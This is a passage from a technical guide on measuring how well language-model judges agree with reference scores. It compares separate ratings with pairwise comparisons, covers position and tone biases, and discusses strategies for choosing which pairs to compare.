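Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74 and the best answer scores 0.90. Recovery is the share of that 0.16 difference that the judge gains over random picking. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picks. At least two answers tied for its highest rating in 99% of prompts.

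A short derivation shows why 0.47 revealed so little about these picks:

1. Write each rating as the average rating for its prompt plus a deviation from that average. Do the same for the reference scores.
2. The deviations add up to zero within each prompt, so the covariance between ratings and reference scores is the covariance of the prompt averages plus the covariance of the deviations.
3. Dividing by both standard deviations gives

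r = r_between × √(b_J × b_R) + r_within × √(w_J × w_R)

Here r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation between the deviations. The judge's variance has a share b_J between prompts and a share w_J within prompts, and b_R and w_R are the same shares for the reference.

In Landesberg's data, b_J is the 74% mentioned earlier and b_R is 81%, so the weights are √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.77 and √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.22. Agreement within prompts contributed only 0.27 × 0.22 = 0.06 of the overall 0.47. If the judge had ordered answers at random within prompts, the overall correlation would have been about 0.41. A perfect correlation within prompts would have raised it to only 0.63.

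The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations is smaller when most of the variation lies within prompts. Landesberg also used 512 mathematics prompts, each with 32 answers marked correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts, and the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts.

A separate test compared five judges on 500 of the Arena prompts:

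| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the correlation within prompts for all five, as a simple model predicts. Suppose quality and ratings within a prompt follow bell curves with correlation r, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. An answer rated s then has an expected quality of r × s. The highest of four ratings averages about 1.03, so the judge's pick has an average quality of 1.03r. A perfect pick would average 1.03 and a random one 0, so recovery equals r.

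Adjusting the scores can raise the overall correlation without improving the picks. Landesberg fitted a rising curve to convert each judge's ratings to the reference scale. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, falling by 0.3 points, because a rising curve cannot reverse the order of two answers.

These results probably measure agreement with another set of model scores, since Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier project. The prompts and the five model configurations match those in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. If the reference is the same, GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5. But it would then be odd that GPT-5 itself agreed with the reference so much less than GPT-5.2 did. The derivation holds regardless of who supplied the scores, but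 the correlations are weak evidence about how well these judges match people.

### How easy pairs inflate agreement

Landesberg's data also include a fifth answer to each prompt, from a model told to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the ratings of the other four answers did not change. Agreement on pairs where both the judge and the reference had a preference rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%.

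The fifth answer adds four easy pairs to the original six for each prompt, and the judge got 98.2% of the easy pairs right. It gave the two answers different ratings in only about two of the original six pairs, so easy pairs made up about two-thirds of the pairs it ordered. This inflated overall agreement, while agreement on the original pairs was still 67.6%. Measuring agreement within prompts does not prevent this, because each easy pair also compares two answers to the same prompt.

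Text F has the same effect in the six-text example. Without it, tau-a falls from 0.60 to 0.40, tau-b from 0.77 to 0.63 and tie-adjusted accuracy from 80% to 70%, even though the judge's ratings of the other five texts are unchanged. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) similarly warn that in research on search engines, including more systems of widely varying quality can raise the correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one, even if the judge can't distinguish the best systems from each other.

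A test set should therefore resemble the choices the judge will face. If a teacher wants to rank the 30 best essays, a correlation over all 300 may be a poor measure of how well the judge will do.

### Reporting agreement by the size of the human gap

Accuracy at different gaps also shows how much of a result comes from easy pairs. For the six texts, it is:

| Share of readers who prefer the better text | Pairs | Tied by the judge | Tie-adjusted accuracy |
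|---|---|---|---|
| 55–60% | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 69–77% | 4 | 3 | 62.5% |
| 86% or more | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the room for improvement is in the middle row, which contains B's ties with C, D and E. Adding or removing a text like F changes the number of pairs only in the bottom row.

With real data, the analyst has to group pairs by fitted scores, and errors in those scores will put some pairs in the wrong band. A few wide bands are therefore better than many narrow ones. The analyst should also report the number of pairs and the human ceiling for each band.

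Dilanni and Deutsch propose a single number that gives large score gaps more weight. For every pair of items in the same group, they take the difference between the human scores and the difference between the judge's scores, then correlate these differences over all groups. In their tests, one metric used only the translation, not the source sentence, so it could detect clumsy writing but not most errors of meaning. It ranked sixth of 26 by the accuracy measure with tie calibration, but a more plausible 16th by this correlation.

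This correlation is sensitive to outliers and depends on the spacing of the ratings as well as their order. For the six texts it is 0.96, largely because F is so far below the rest, and it barely reflects the four-way tie. It is best used alongside accuracy by gap.

### Choosing a measure for the task

Comparing only group averages, such as the average quality of two models' answers, requires much less agreement on individual items, because random errors cancel out over many items. Landesberg and Narayan tested this with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap judge. Its raw averages ordered 90.9% of the pairs of model configurations the same way as the reference. This was a fairly easy test, since four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful configuration.

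Averaging does not remove errors that are all in the same direction. The 95% confidence intervals around the raw averages never contained the reference value. Landesberg and Narayan converted the ratings to the reference scale with a curve fitted to the ordinary configuration's answers. This worked for three of the other configurations, but overestimated the unhelpful one by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error that large could reverse the order of two groups whose true averages are close. They recommend checking for such errors by collecting about 50 to 200 reference labels for each group and testing whether the average error is zero.

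| Use | Main measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking a whole list | Tau-a or tie-adjusted accuracy | Tie rate, and accuracy by size of human gap |
| Ranking items within each group | The same measures, calculated in each group and averaged | Number of groups where the judge tied everything |
| Picking the best item | Recovery, and how often the pick is the best item | How often items tie for the top rating |
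| Comparing group averages | Share of group pairs in the right order | Average error in each group, with its sign |

Confidence intervals for grouped data should come from resampling whole groups, as Landesberg did with prompts. Resampling individual pairs would make the intervals too narrow, because pairs that share an answer also share any error in its rating.

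## Testing whether side-by-side judging does better than separate ratings

If separate ratings leave some items tied or in the wrong order, we can show the judge two items together and ask which is better. Whether this helps depends on why the ratings failed, and sometimes a method that takes less compute works just as well.

### Three explanations for lost order

In the six-text example, the judge gave both B and C a 4, although 69% of readers prefer B.

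The output scale may be too coarse. If the judge's impression corresponds to 4.3 for B and 3.9 for C, both round to 4 on a whole-number scale. A finer score, such as the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, would put B first.

Alternatively, the judge may apply its scale unevenly. Suppose B is about zoos and C is about taxis, and the judge sets a higher standard when it reads an essay about zoos alone. It might then rate B at 3.8 and C at 3.9. Both still round to 4, but in this case a finer scale would put C first. The judge needs a common standard, and including the same rated examples in every prompt might provide one.

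Finally, some differences may show only side by side. Suppose B answers an objection that C ignores. A judge that reads C alone may not notice the omission, and may rate both essays 4.0. The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in 1996 that people have the same difficulty, and called the idea the evaluability hypothesis. In one of his experiments, people valued two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the undamaged one. A torn cover is an obvious defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the larger one.

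The explanations predict different results for different remedies:

| Cause of the lost order | Reading the same ratings more finely | Adding the same rated examples to every prompt | Showing the two items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse output | Recovers the order | Adds little | Recovers the order |
| Uneven standard | Adds little | Recovers the order | Recovers the order |
| Difference visible only side by side | Adds little | Adds little | Recovers the order |

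Showing the items together helps in every row of the table, so a test that only compares plain ratings with comparisons cannot identify the cause. The test also has to include at least one of the other remedies. The table is simplified, because a judge can have all three problems at once and comparisons introduce their own errors.

### Results that favour comparisons

Landesberg tested side-by-side judging and separate ratings on the same pairs. GPT-5 had already rated the answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It then read 7,000 pairs of these answers and chose the better answer in each or declared a tie.

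| | Separate ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy, ignoring ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-adjusted accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when picking the better of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that the ratings had tied. The reference ranked one answer higher in 3,662 of these. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them, and its accuracy on them was 78.5%. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which improve the results in both columns. The reference scores again probably came from a model.

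GPT-5 could clearly tell many of the tied answers apart. Landesberg attributes much of the loss to coarse output, but this result fits the other two explanations equally well. In a smaller but more informative experiment on 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge rate each answer five times and averaged the ratings. The share of prompts with a tie for the top rating fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. If coarse output were the whole problem, breaking so many ties would probably have helped more.

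Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, found a similar pattern in very different material. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from feedback. Two Gemini models read 2,046 short descriptions of simulated moon landings. They rated each one from 0 to 10, compared them in pairs, or ranked them in groups of about seven. Yu checked the results against the simulator's score for each flight.

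| Judge | Accuracy of ratings | Accuracy of group rankings | Accuracy of paired comparisons | Pairs tied by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

By tie-adjusted accuracy, Flash, the stronger model, was better than Flash-Lite at ranking the flights but worse at rating them. It gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so its ratings lost distinctions that its rankings contained. This fits the coarse-output explanation.

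Ties may not account for the whole gap. Flash's ratings were 55.3% accurate with half the pairs tied, which means they were right on about 61% of the pairs they ordered, still below the 66% for comparisons. Ratings also fell furthest behind on flights with clearly different outcomes, where comparisons were 10 to 15 points more accurate, whereas a coarse scale used evenly would mostly miss small differences. When outcomes were nearly tied, every format was close to chance.

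The result that seems to favour comparisons most strongly comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew the intended order of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a detailed checklist or compared them in pairs.

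Comparisons favoured the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, and checklist scores 54.2%. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7 minutes. The researchers then pooled all the judgments on each task, and the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists. This gap is so large partly because pooling many judgments can turn a modest majority into a nearly certain order. Eight language models also did better with comparisons than with checklists.

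Of all the results in these studies, this one comes closest to supporting the side-by-side explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. But a single overall rating could capture those qualities too, and the study did not test one. The checklists also caused some of the trouble. About three-quarters of the score comparisons on individual checklist items were ties, and GPT-5.4's checklist results improved substantially when the researchers ignored penalty points.

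Length complicates the result further, because the answers meant to be better were usually longer. The researchers collected 300 extra comparisons with the length difference reversed, and estimated that length could account for about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without that effect, comparisons would have favoured the answer meant to be better about 56% of the time, only slightly more often than the checklists did. But a thorough legal answer may need more words, so length is not necessarily a distraction.

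*LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) found that comparisons matched human essay scores much better than separate ratings did on two standard collections. GPT-4o's ratings had average rank correlations with human scores of 0.585 and 0.285, while comparisons reached 0.732 and 0.730. However, the comparisons were converted into scores by a neural network that also received a numerical summary of each essay's text. The network could therefore learn about one essay from comparisons between similar ones, and the separate ratings had no such help.

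They also tested a method that rates several traits of each essay separately and combines the results. With GPT-4o, it reached 0.589 on the first collection and 0.695 on the second, where it closed about 90% of the gap between plain ratings and comparisons, although the judge never saw two essays together. Combining several ratings gives a finer score, so this result supports the explanation that plain ratings do worse because they are too coarse. But the judge may also have done better because the trait descriptions gave it more detail about what to look for.

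### Results that favour ratings

Licht and colleagues gave ratings a better chance by using probability-weighted averages. Their models rated texts from 1 to 9 in the three collections on immigration fear, negative campaign advertisements and congressional grandstanding. The same models also compared the pairs that people had compared, in both orders, and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts. They then measured how well each method ranked 100 test texts per collection against the human scores. With five examples in the prompt, the rank correlations were:

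| Model | Fear, compared | Fear, rated | Negativity, compared | Negativity, rated | Grandstanding, compared | Grandstanding, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

Ratings matched or beat comparisons in all 12 cases, though several differences are small enough to be chance. On grandstanding, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.65 with ratings and 0.54 with comparisons. Comparing all 38,348 pairs of congressional statements in both orders takes 76,696 model calls, about 22 times as many as rating each statement once.

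Licht and colleagues also report that comparisons did better than plain ratings, so the order from worst to best was plain ratings, comparisons, then probability-weighted ratings. Comparisons lost their advantage once the ratings were read more finely, as the coarse-output explanation predicts.

With Qwen-2.5-72B on grandstanding, the comparisons still matched as many individual human verdicts as the ratings did. The spacing of their fitted scores was also closer to that of the human scores, with a typical error of 0.19 compared with 0.29 for ratings. Someone who needs to know how far apart two statements are might therefore prefer comparisons. Random error from having only about 20 verdicts per text may explain part of the comparisons' lower correlation.

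In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) examined the order of the scores separately from their position on the scale. GPT-4o-mini judged the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also made 1,160 comparisons, ten per paper. Huang and Zhou turned the comparisons into scores with Elo, a chess rating system that updates both players' scores after each game. The rank correlation with the average reviewer score was 0.422 for ratings and 0.410 for Elo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

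Elo's large apparent advantage in deciding which papers to reject was measured with a cut-off of 6, which meant something different for each method. The researchers had stretched the Elo scores to fill the range from 1 to 10, while 97% of the ratings lay between 6 and 8. Applied to the Elo scores, the cut-off rejected 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6. Applied to the ratings, it rejected only 4.3%.

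To correct for this, Huang and Zhou moved each method's cut-off until it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did, which leaves the rankings unchanged. They then calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, on all 11,513 scored submissions. Kappa for the ratings rose from 0.004 to 0.112, above the 0.079 for Elo. The earlier advantage of comparisons had come from where the scores fell on the scale, which doesn't affect the ranking.

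Ratings also did better when both methods used the same number of model calls. Comparing each paper ten times takes five calls per paper, because each call covers two papers. When the researchers instead used five calls to rate each paper repeatedly and averaged the ratings, the correlation rose from 0.396 for a single rating to 0.482, compared with 0.410 for Elo. The increase could reflect finer scores, less random error, or both. Elo is not the best way to use the comparisons, since its scores depend on their order. A Bradley–Terry fit might have narrowed the gap.

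Landesberg also ran a budgeted test in which the judge had to pick the best of four answers. Rating the answers took four calls per prompt, and comparing every pair took six.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from ratings | Recovery from all six comparisons | Recovery from comparisons with the same number of tokens as ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

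Comparisons did worse than separate ratings for both judges, even though comparing every pair used more than twice as many tokens. But the samples are very small. In Landesberg's main test, 5,000 prompts gave a margin of error of about 2 points for recovery. Scaling that up gives roughly 16 points for 100 prompts and 25 for 40, more than the differences in the table. Oddly, GPT-5's ratings recovered 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main test. That gap is too large to be chance, so the two tests must differ in some other way.

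In another analysis by Landesberg, comparisons did better than ratings instead. On 3,741 prompts with at least some comparisons, counting wins gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for ratings. Almost none of these prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. Neither analysis settles whether GPT-5 should rate or compare when choosing among four answers.

### How comparisons can amplify a bias

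Even a slight bias can decide a comparison between items of similar quality. Suppose two answers are equally good, but an assertive tone raises the judge's impression of one from 4.0 to 4.2. When the judge rates them separately in whole numbers, both get a 4. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge picks the assertive answer because only the tone separates them.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, report that pairwise comparisons amplify the biased preferences of model judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the effect with four open-weight judges. They used prompts with strict format rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only those rules. They then rewrote answers that followed every rule, making them sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. When rating answers separately,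 the judges gave those of equal quality the same rating 85–93% of the time, but when comparing them side by side, they declared a tie only 2–7% of the time.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues used ordinary chat answers and rewrote the answer in each pair that the judge had liked less. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two side by side and 9% when rating them separately.

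Part of this difference is expected, because coarse ratings change less in response to anything, including real improvements. But tone also affected ratings less when one answer was truly worse. The researchers gave an assertive tone to answers that broke at least one of three rules, then checked whether two larger judges still preferred the answer that followed them all. Accuracy fell sharply when the judges compared answers side by side, especially if the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same when they rated each answer separately.

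Reading the ratings more finely would make them less coarse, but it might also bring back some of the bias seen in comparisons, because it would pick up small effects of tone.

Whether such a bias harms a ranking depends on the reference. If readers also prefer assertive essays, a judge that favors them will match the readers' ordering better. If the teacher wants to rank essays by the quality of their evidence, comparisons may order many near ties by tone instead.

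### Which explanation fits best

| Test | Ratings used | Better method | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg, 7,000 pairs | One per answer | Comparisons | Any of the three |
| Yu | One per flight | Comparisons | Mostly coarse output |
| Yang and colleagues | Checklist totals | Comparisons | Possibly side-by-side differences, but the checklists and answer length confuse the result |
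| Shibata and Miyamura | One per essay | Comparisons | Partly coarse output |
| Licht and colleagues | Probability-weighted averages | Ratings | Coarse output |
| Huang and Zhou, equal budget | Average of five | Ratings | Coarse output or random error |
| Landesberg, best of four | One per answer | Ratings | None, because the samples are too small |

Side-by-side judging did better mainly against plain ratings or checklists, and did worse both times the researchers averaged the ratings. The best-supported explanation is therefore that separate ratings are too coarse, and averaging is the first remedy to try. The studies used different judges, material and references, so this evidence is suggestive rather than controlled.

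There is less evidence that judges apply their scales unevenly. In Licht and colleagues' study, five examples raised Qwen-2.5-32B's correlation on immigration fear from 0.71 to 0.85 for ratings and from 0.68 to 0.85 for comparisons. If the examples had only helped the model apply the scale more evenly, they should have done little for comparisons, so they probably taught it what counts as fear.

The evidence on whether side-by-side judging does better is mixed. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score papers in groups of five. The group scores had a correlation of 0.388 with reviewer scores, no better than the 0.422 for papers rated alone. But on 126 papers with citation data, the group scores had a correlation of 0.380 with later citations, compared with 0.238 for separate ratings. Scoring papers together may have captured something that predicts citations, though the sample is small and citations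 are a poor substitute for readers' comparisons.

### A small test on your own items

The teacher with 300 essays could set aside 20 to draw examples from and divide the other 280 into 140 pairs. The reference scores within each pair should differ by at least 1, so that most readers agree on which essay is better. About 100 pairs should have tied ratings. The other 40 should have different ratings, because side-by-side judging can also reverse an order that was already right.

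1. Record the tie-adjusted accuracy of the original ratings on both sets of pairs.
2. Read the ratings more finely, using probability-weighted averages or the average of five new ratings of each essay.
3. Rate the essays again with the same five human-rated examples in every prompt, and read these ratings in the same way.
4. Have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This takes 280 calls, the same as rating each essay once.
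5. Calculate the accuracy of each method on the same pairs. To estimate the overall effect, weight the two sets by how common such pairs are in the whole collection.

If the finer reading does about as well as the comparisons, the output was too coarse and comparisons are unnecessary. If the examples close a gap that the finer reading left, the judge was probably applying its scale unevenly, or didn't understand what the teacher wanted. Adding examples to the comparisons too can help distinguish these two explanations, because a better understanding of the task should improve both formats. If only the comparisons do well, the judge probably needs to see the essays together.

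The teacher should also check how often the judge and the readers each pick the longer essay. If the judge picks it in 70% of comparisons and readers in 55%, the judge is probably picking some essays because they are longer.

A test of this size can detect only large differences. If two methods disagree on 30 of the 100 tied pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance. A gain as large as the one Landesberg found on tied pairs, about 28 points over a coin toss, would be obvious.

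Good accuracy on separate pairs doesn't guarantee a good ranking, because the comparisons still have to be combined into one order. If comparisons do better in the first test, the teacher can use both methods to rank the same 30 essays. Comparing each essay ten times takes 150 calls, the same as rating each one five times, although the comparison prompts are longer. The method with the higher tau-a against the reference is the better choice for the full collection.

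## Choosing which pairs to compare when the ratings leave the order open

If side-by-side judging does better in the small test, the teacher still doesn't have to compare every pair of essays. The ratings already separate most strong essays from weak ones, so the teacher can mostly compare essays with equal or similar ratings.

*Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023) describes this approach with people as the judges. Participants rated how pleasant ultrasound felt on their skin, using a seven-point scale, then compared stimuli whose ratings were within two points of each other. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons. With a language model as the judge, the procedure is:

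1. Rate every item separately, using probability-weighted or averaged ratings if possible.
2. Put items with equal ratings, or ratings too close to trust, into the same group.
3. Compare each item with several others in its group.
4. Compare some items with items in the groups just above and below. This links the groups and can correct a rating that put an item in the wrong one.
5. Fit one set of scores to all the ratings and verdicts.
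6. Add comparisons in batches and refit. Stop when a new batch changes only the order of near ties.

For step 5, the analyst can choose the scores that maximise

Σ log P(verdict) - Σ (s_i - b × r_i)²/(2v)

The first sum, over verdicts, is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. The second, over items, penalizes scores for moving away from the ratings r_i. The number b converts rating points into latent-score units, and v sets how far scores can move from what the ratings predict. The analyst can choose b and v by checking which values best predict verdicts left out of the fit.

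When b and v are both 1, a single verdict for B over C, which have equal ratings, puts B about 0.67 above C. The judge rated A four points above F, and a single verdict for F over A reduces that lead to about 2.2. Comparisons can therefore settle ties without one verdict reversing a large difference in ratings.

Step 6 needs some care, because adding 50 new verdicts to 3,000 old ones will rarely change the order much, even if it is still unreliable. A better check is to split the verdicts into two random halves, fit each half, and list the pairs that come out in different orders. If nearly all of these pairs have small estimated gaps, further comparisons will gain little.

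### What comparisons gain in the six texts

The judge tied B, C, D and E. The table shows how often the ranking would match a new reader's verdict if comparisons put some or all of these texts in the right order:

| What the comparisons settle | Expected agreement with a new verdict | Share of the shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ties broken at random) | 74.7% | 0% |
| B goes above C, D and E | 79.3% | 78% |
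| The order of C, D and E as well | 80.6% (the ceiling) | 100% |

Real verdicts contain errors, so suppose the judge compares each of the six tied pairs once and its verdicts are as noisy as a single reader's. If we rank the four texts by their wins and break any remaining ties at random, the expected agreement is 77.3%, which recovers 44% of the shortfall. About 92% of that gain comes from the three pairs that include B.

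Near ties also need far more verdicts. It takes about 16 verdicts on B and C to have a 95% chance that most of them favour the better text, and about 270 on C and D. Ordering B and C correctly improves agreement on that pair by 19 points over a coin toss, compared with 5 points for C and D. Each verdict on B and C therefore improves agreement about 60 times as much as one on C and D.

Comparisons help most on pairs that have tied ratings but that readers can tell apart. The analyst doesn't know in advance which pairs these are, so it makes sense to start with a few comparisons for every item in a tied group. B would probably soon stand out. The analyst can then stop comparing C, D and E, unless their exact order matters. A rule that always picks the closest pair would use most of the comparisons on those three, because they stay close no matter how many times readers compare them.

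Repeating the same comparison may not help, since a model at temperature zero may give almost the same answer even if asked 270 times. It is more useful to compare each text with several others and to read the probability the model gives to each answer.

### All pairs, a baseline or a random sample

For the teacher's 300 essays, the main options are:

| Way of choosing pairs | Pairs | Calls, showing each pair in both orders | Main weakness |
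|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 44,850 | 89,700 | Most calls go to pairs with an obvious winner |
| One baseline essay against all others | 299 | 598 | Essays far from the baseline nearly always win or nearly always lose |
| Random pairs, 10 per essay | 1,500 | 3,000 | Few comparisons between close essays |
| Merge sort | Up to 2,189 | Up to 4,378 | An early error can misplace an essay |
| Ratings first, then 10 comparisons per essay with similarly rated ones | 1,500 | 3,000, plus 300 ratings | Depends partly on the ratings |

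Comparing every item with a single baseline works well when judges report how much better one item is, but less well when they only pick a winner. With F as the baseline, the other five texts would each win at least 94% of the time, so their results would barely differ. With B as the baseline, C would win 31% of its comparisons and D 27%. Detecting that difference takes about five times as many verdicts as comparing C and D directly.

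The choice of baseline can also change the order. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 language models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4o ranked above GPT-4-Turbo when Llama-3-70B was the baseline, but below it when Claude 3 Opus was. The two GPT models' win rates against Llama-3-70B were only about one point apart, so this reversal alone could be chance. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964.

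Comparing every pair is often unnecessary. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* tested random pairing on US medical licensing questions. The researchers repeatedly matched a question with whichever eligible question had the fewest comparisons, until every question had at least 40. They then fitted scores to smaller random samples of these comparisons. For the best judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation with the questions' real difficulty was 0.384 with 5 comparisons per question, 0.412 with 10 and 0.424 with 40. Most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

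More comparisons barely improved a weak judge's results. Gemma 3 27B's correlation rose only from 0.158 with 5 comparisons per question to 0.174 with 40. The teacher should therefore choose a good judge before paying for more comparisons.

### Sorting with noisy verdicts

Choosing each pair based on earlier verdicts can save comparisons. Six texts have 720 possible orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes. Nine comparisons can distinguish at most 2⁹ = 512 orders, so sorting six texts takes at least ten comparisons in the worst case, even if the judge never makes a mistake. In general, the worst case for n texts takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, rounded up, which is 2,042 for 300 essays.

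Ratings lower this minimum. If the judge has correctly placed A first and F last, only 24 orders remain, and sorting the other four texts takes at least five comparisons. If the ratings correctly divide 300 essays into four groups of 75, the minimum falls from 2,042 to 1,454.

Merge sort comes close to these limits. It splits the items in half, sorts each half the same way, then merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best remaining item from each. For six texts it takes at most 11 comparisons.

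These counts assume that every verdict is right. To find the correct order, a sort must compare each pair of neighbours directly, because no other comparison can show which of the two comes first. If each verdict is as noisy as a single reader's, the chance that all five neighbouring pairs are judged correctly is 0.73 × 0.69 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.94 = 14%. A sort that asks about each pair once will therefore get the full order wrong at least 86% of the time. Most of these failures come from mistakes in ordering C, D and E, so they do little harm.

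Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, adapted merge sort to uncertain verdicts in a method called PairS. The simple version always follows the judge's preference. The fuller version keeps several possible rankings at once:

1. The judge compares the best remaining items from two sorted lists, and the software reads the probability it gives to each.
2. If the judge is confident, the preferred item goes next.
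3. If the judge is uncertain, the software keeps two versions of the ranking, one with each item next.
4. The software scores each version by multiplying the probabilities of the choices that produced it, and drops the lowest-scoring versions when there are too many.

This lets a merge recover from an early mistake. The number of comparisons ranges from roughly n log n to n², depending on how many alternatives the software keeps.

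In tests on the coherence of 16 summaries at a time, the simple version of PairS needed only about 30% as many comparisons as Elo with random pairs to agree equally well with human scores. A Bradley–Terry fit would probably have been a stronger baseline than Elo. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the fuller version had a correlation of 0.53 with human coherence scores, compared with 0.45 for probability-weighted ratings. But with GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain ratings did better than PairS on factual consistency, at 0.49 against 0.45. People had given 86.7% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so the two summaries in most pairs had the same human score.

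For very large collections, Liu and colleagues sort a sample and then place every other item by binary search. The judge compares a new item with the middle item of the sorted sample, then with the middle item of the half where it belongs, and so on. With 100 sorted items, each new one takes at most seven comparisons. Items that land in the same gap remain tied, so they may need another round of comparisons.

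Xu, Ruis and colleagues use a similar search to add a model to an existing ranking. They refit the scores after each match to choose the next opponent, and the new model faces about log₂ as many opponents as there are models already ranked. An essay added late to a ranking of 300 would face about eight. But each match in their study covered many instructions, so one verdict per opponent would be much less reliable.

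### Position bias

A judge may prefer an item because of where it appears in the prompt, and this can badly distort a tournament. In the tournament format studied by Gondara and colleagues, the software compared every pair of answers once, always showing the one listed earlier first. Listing order had almost nothing to do with quality, so the first of four answers should have won about 25% of the time. With Nemotron as the judge, it won 67.5% of the time. DeepSeek had the opposite bias, choosing the last-listed answer in 44.6% of cases.

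The researchers measured the bias by having each judge compare 500 pairs in both orders, using verdicts from -2 (strongly prefers the second answer) to +2 (strongly prefers the first). If q is the preference for one answer and b is the preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when that answer comes first and -q + b when it comes second. Averaging the two verdicts gives b. This bias was +0.89 for Nemotron and -0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen.

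They also had each judge compare an answer with itself, where any verdict other than a tie must come from the answer's position. Nemotron declared a tie only 42.3% of the time. DeepSeek did so 95.8% of the time but still had a clear bias on pairs of different answers, so a judge can do well on this test and still need correcting.

The simplest correction, used in the small test, is to count a pair as a tie if the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Liu and colleagues instead averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders. This raised Mistral 7B's correlation with human coherence scores from 0.256 to 0.329, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0.368 to 0.385.

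The two orders most often give conflicting verdicts when the items are close. If a judge with no random error adds 0.5 to the score of the item shown first, its verdict will change with the order whenever the latent scores differ by less than 0.5. Showing both orders removes this bias but leaves all such pairs tied. To break these ties, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, had one of their judges rate the two answers separately and chose the one with the higher rating.

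A second approach is to estimate the bias as part of the fit. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add an order term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = s_i - s_j + a × b

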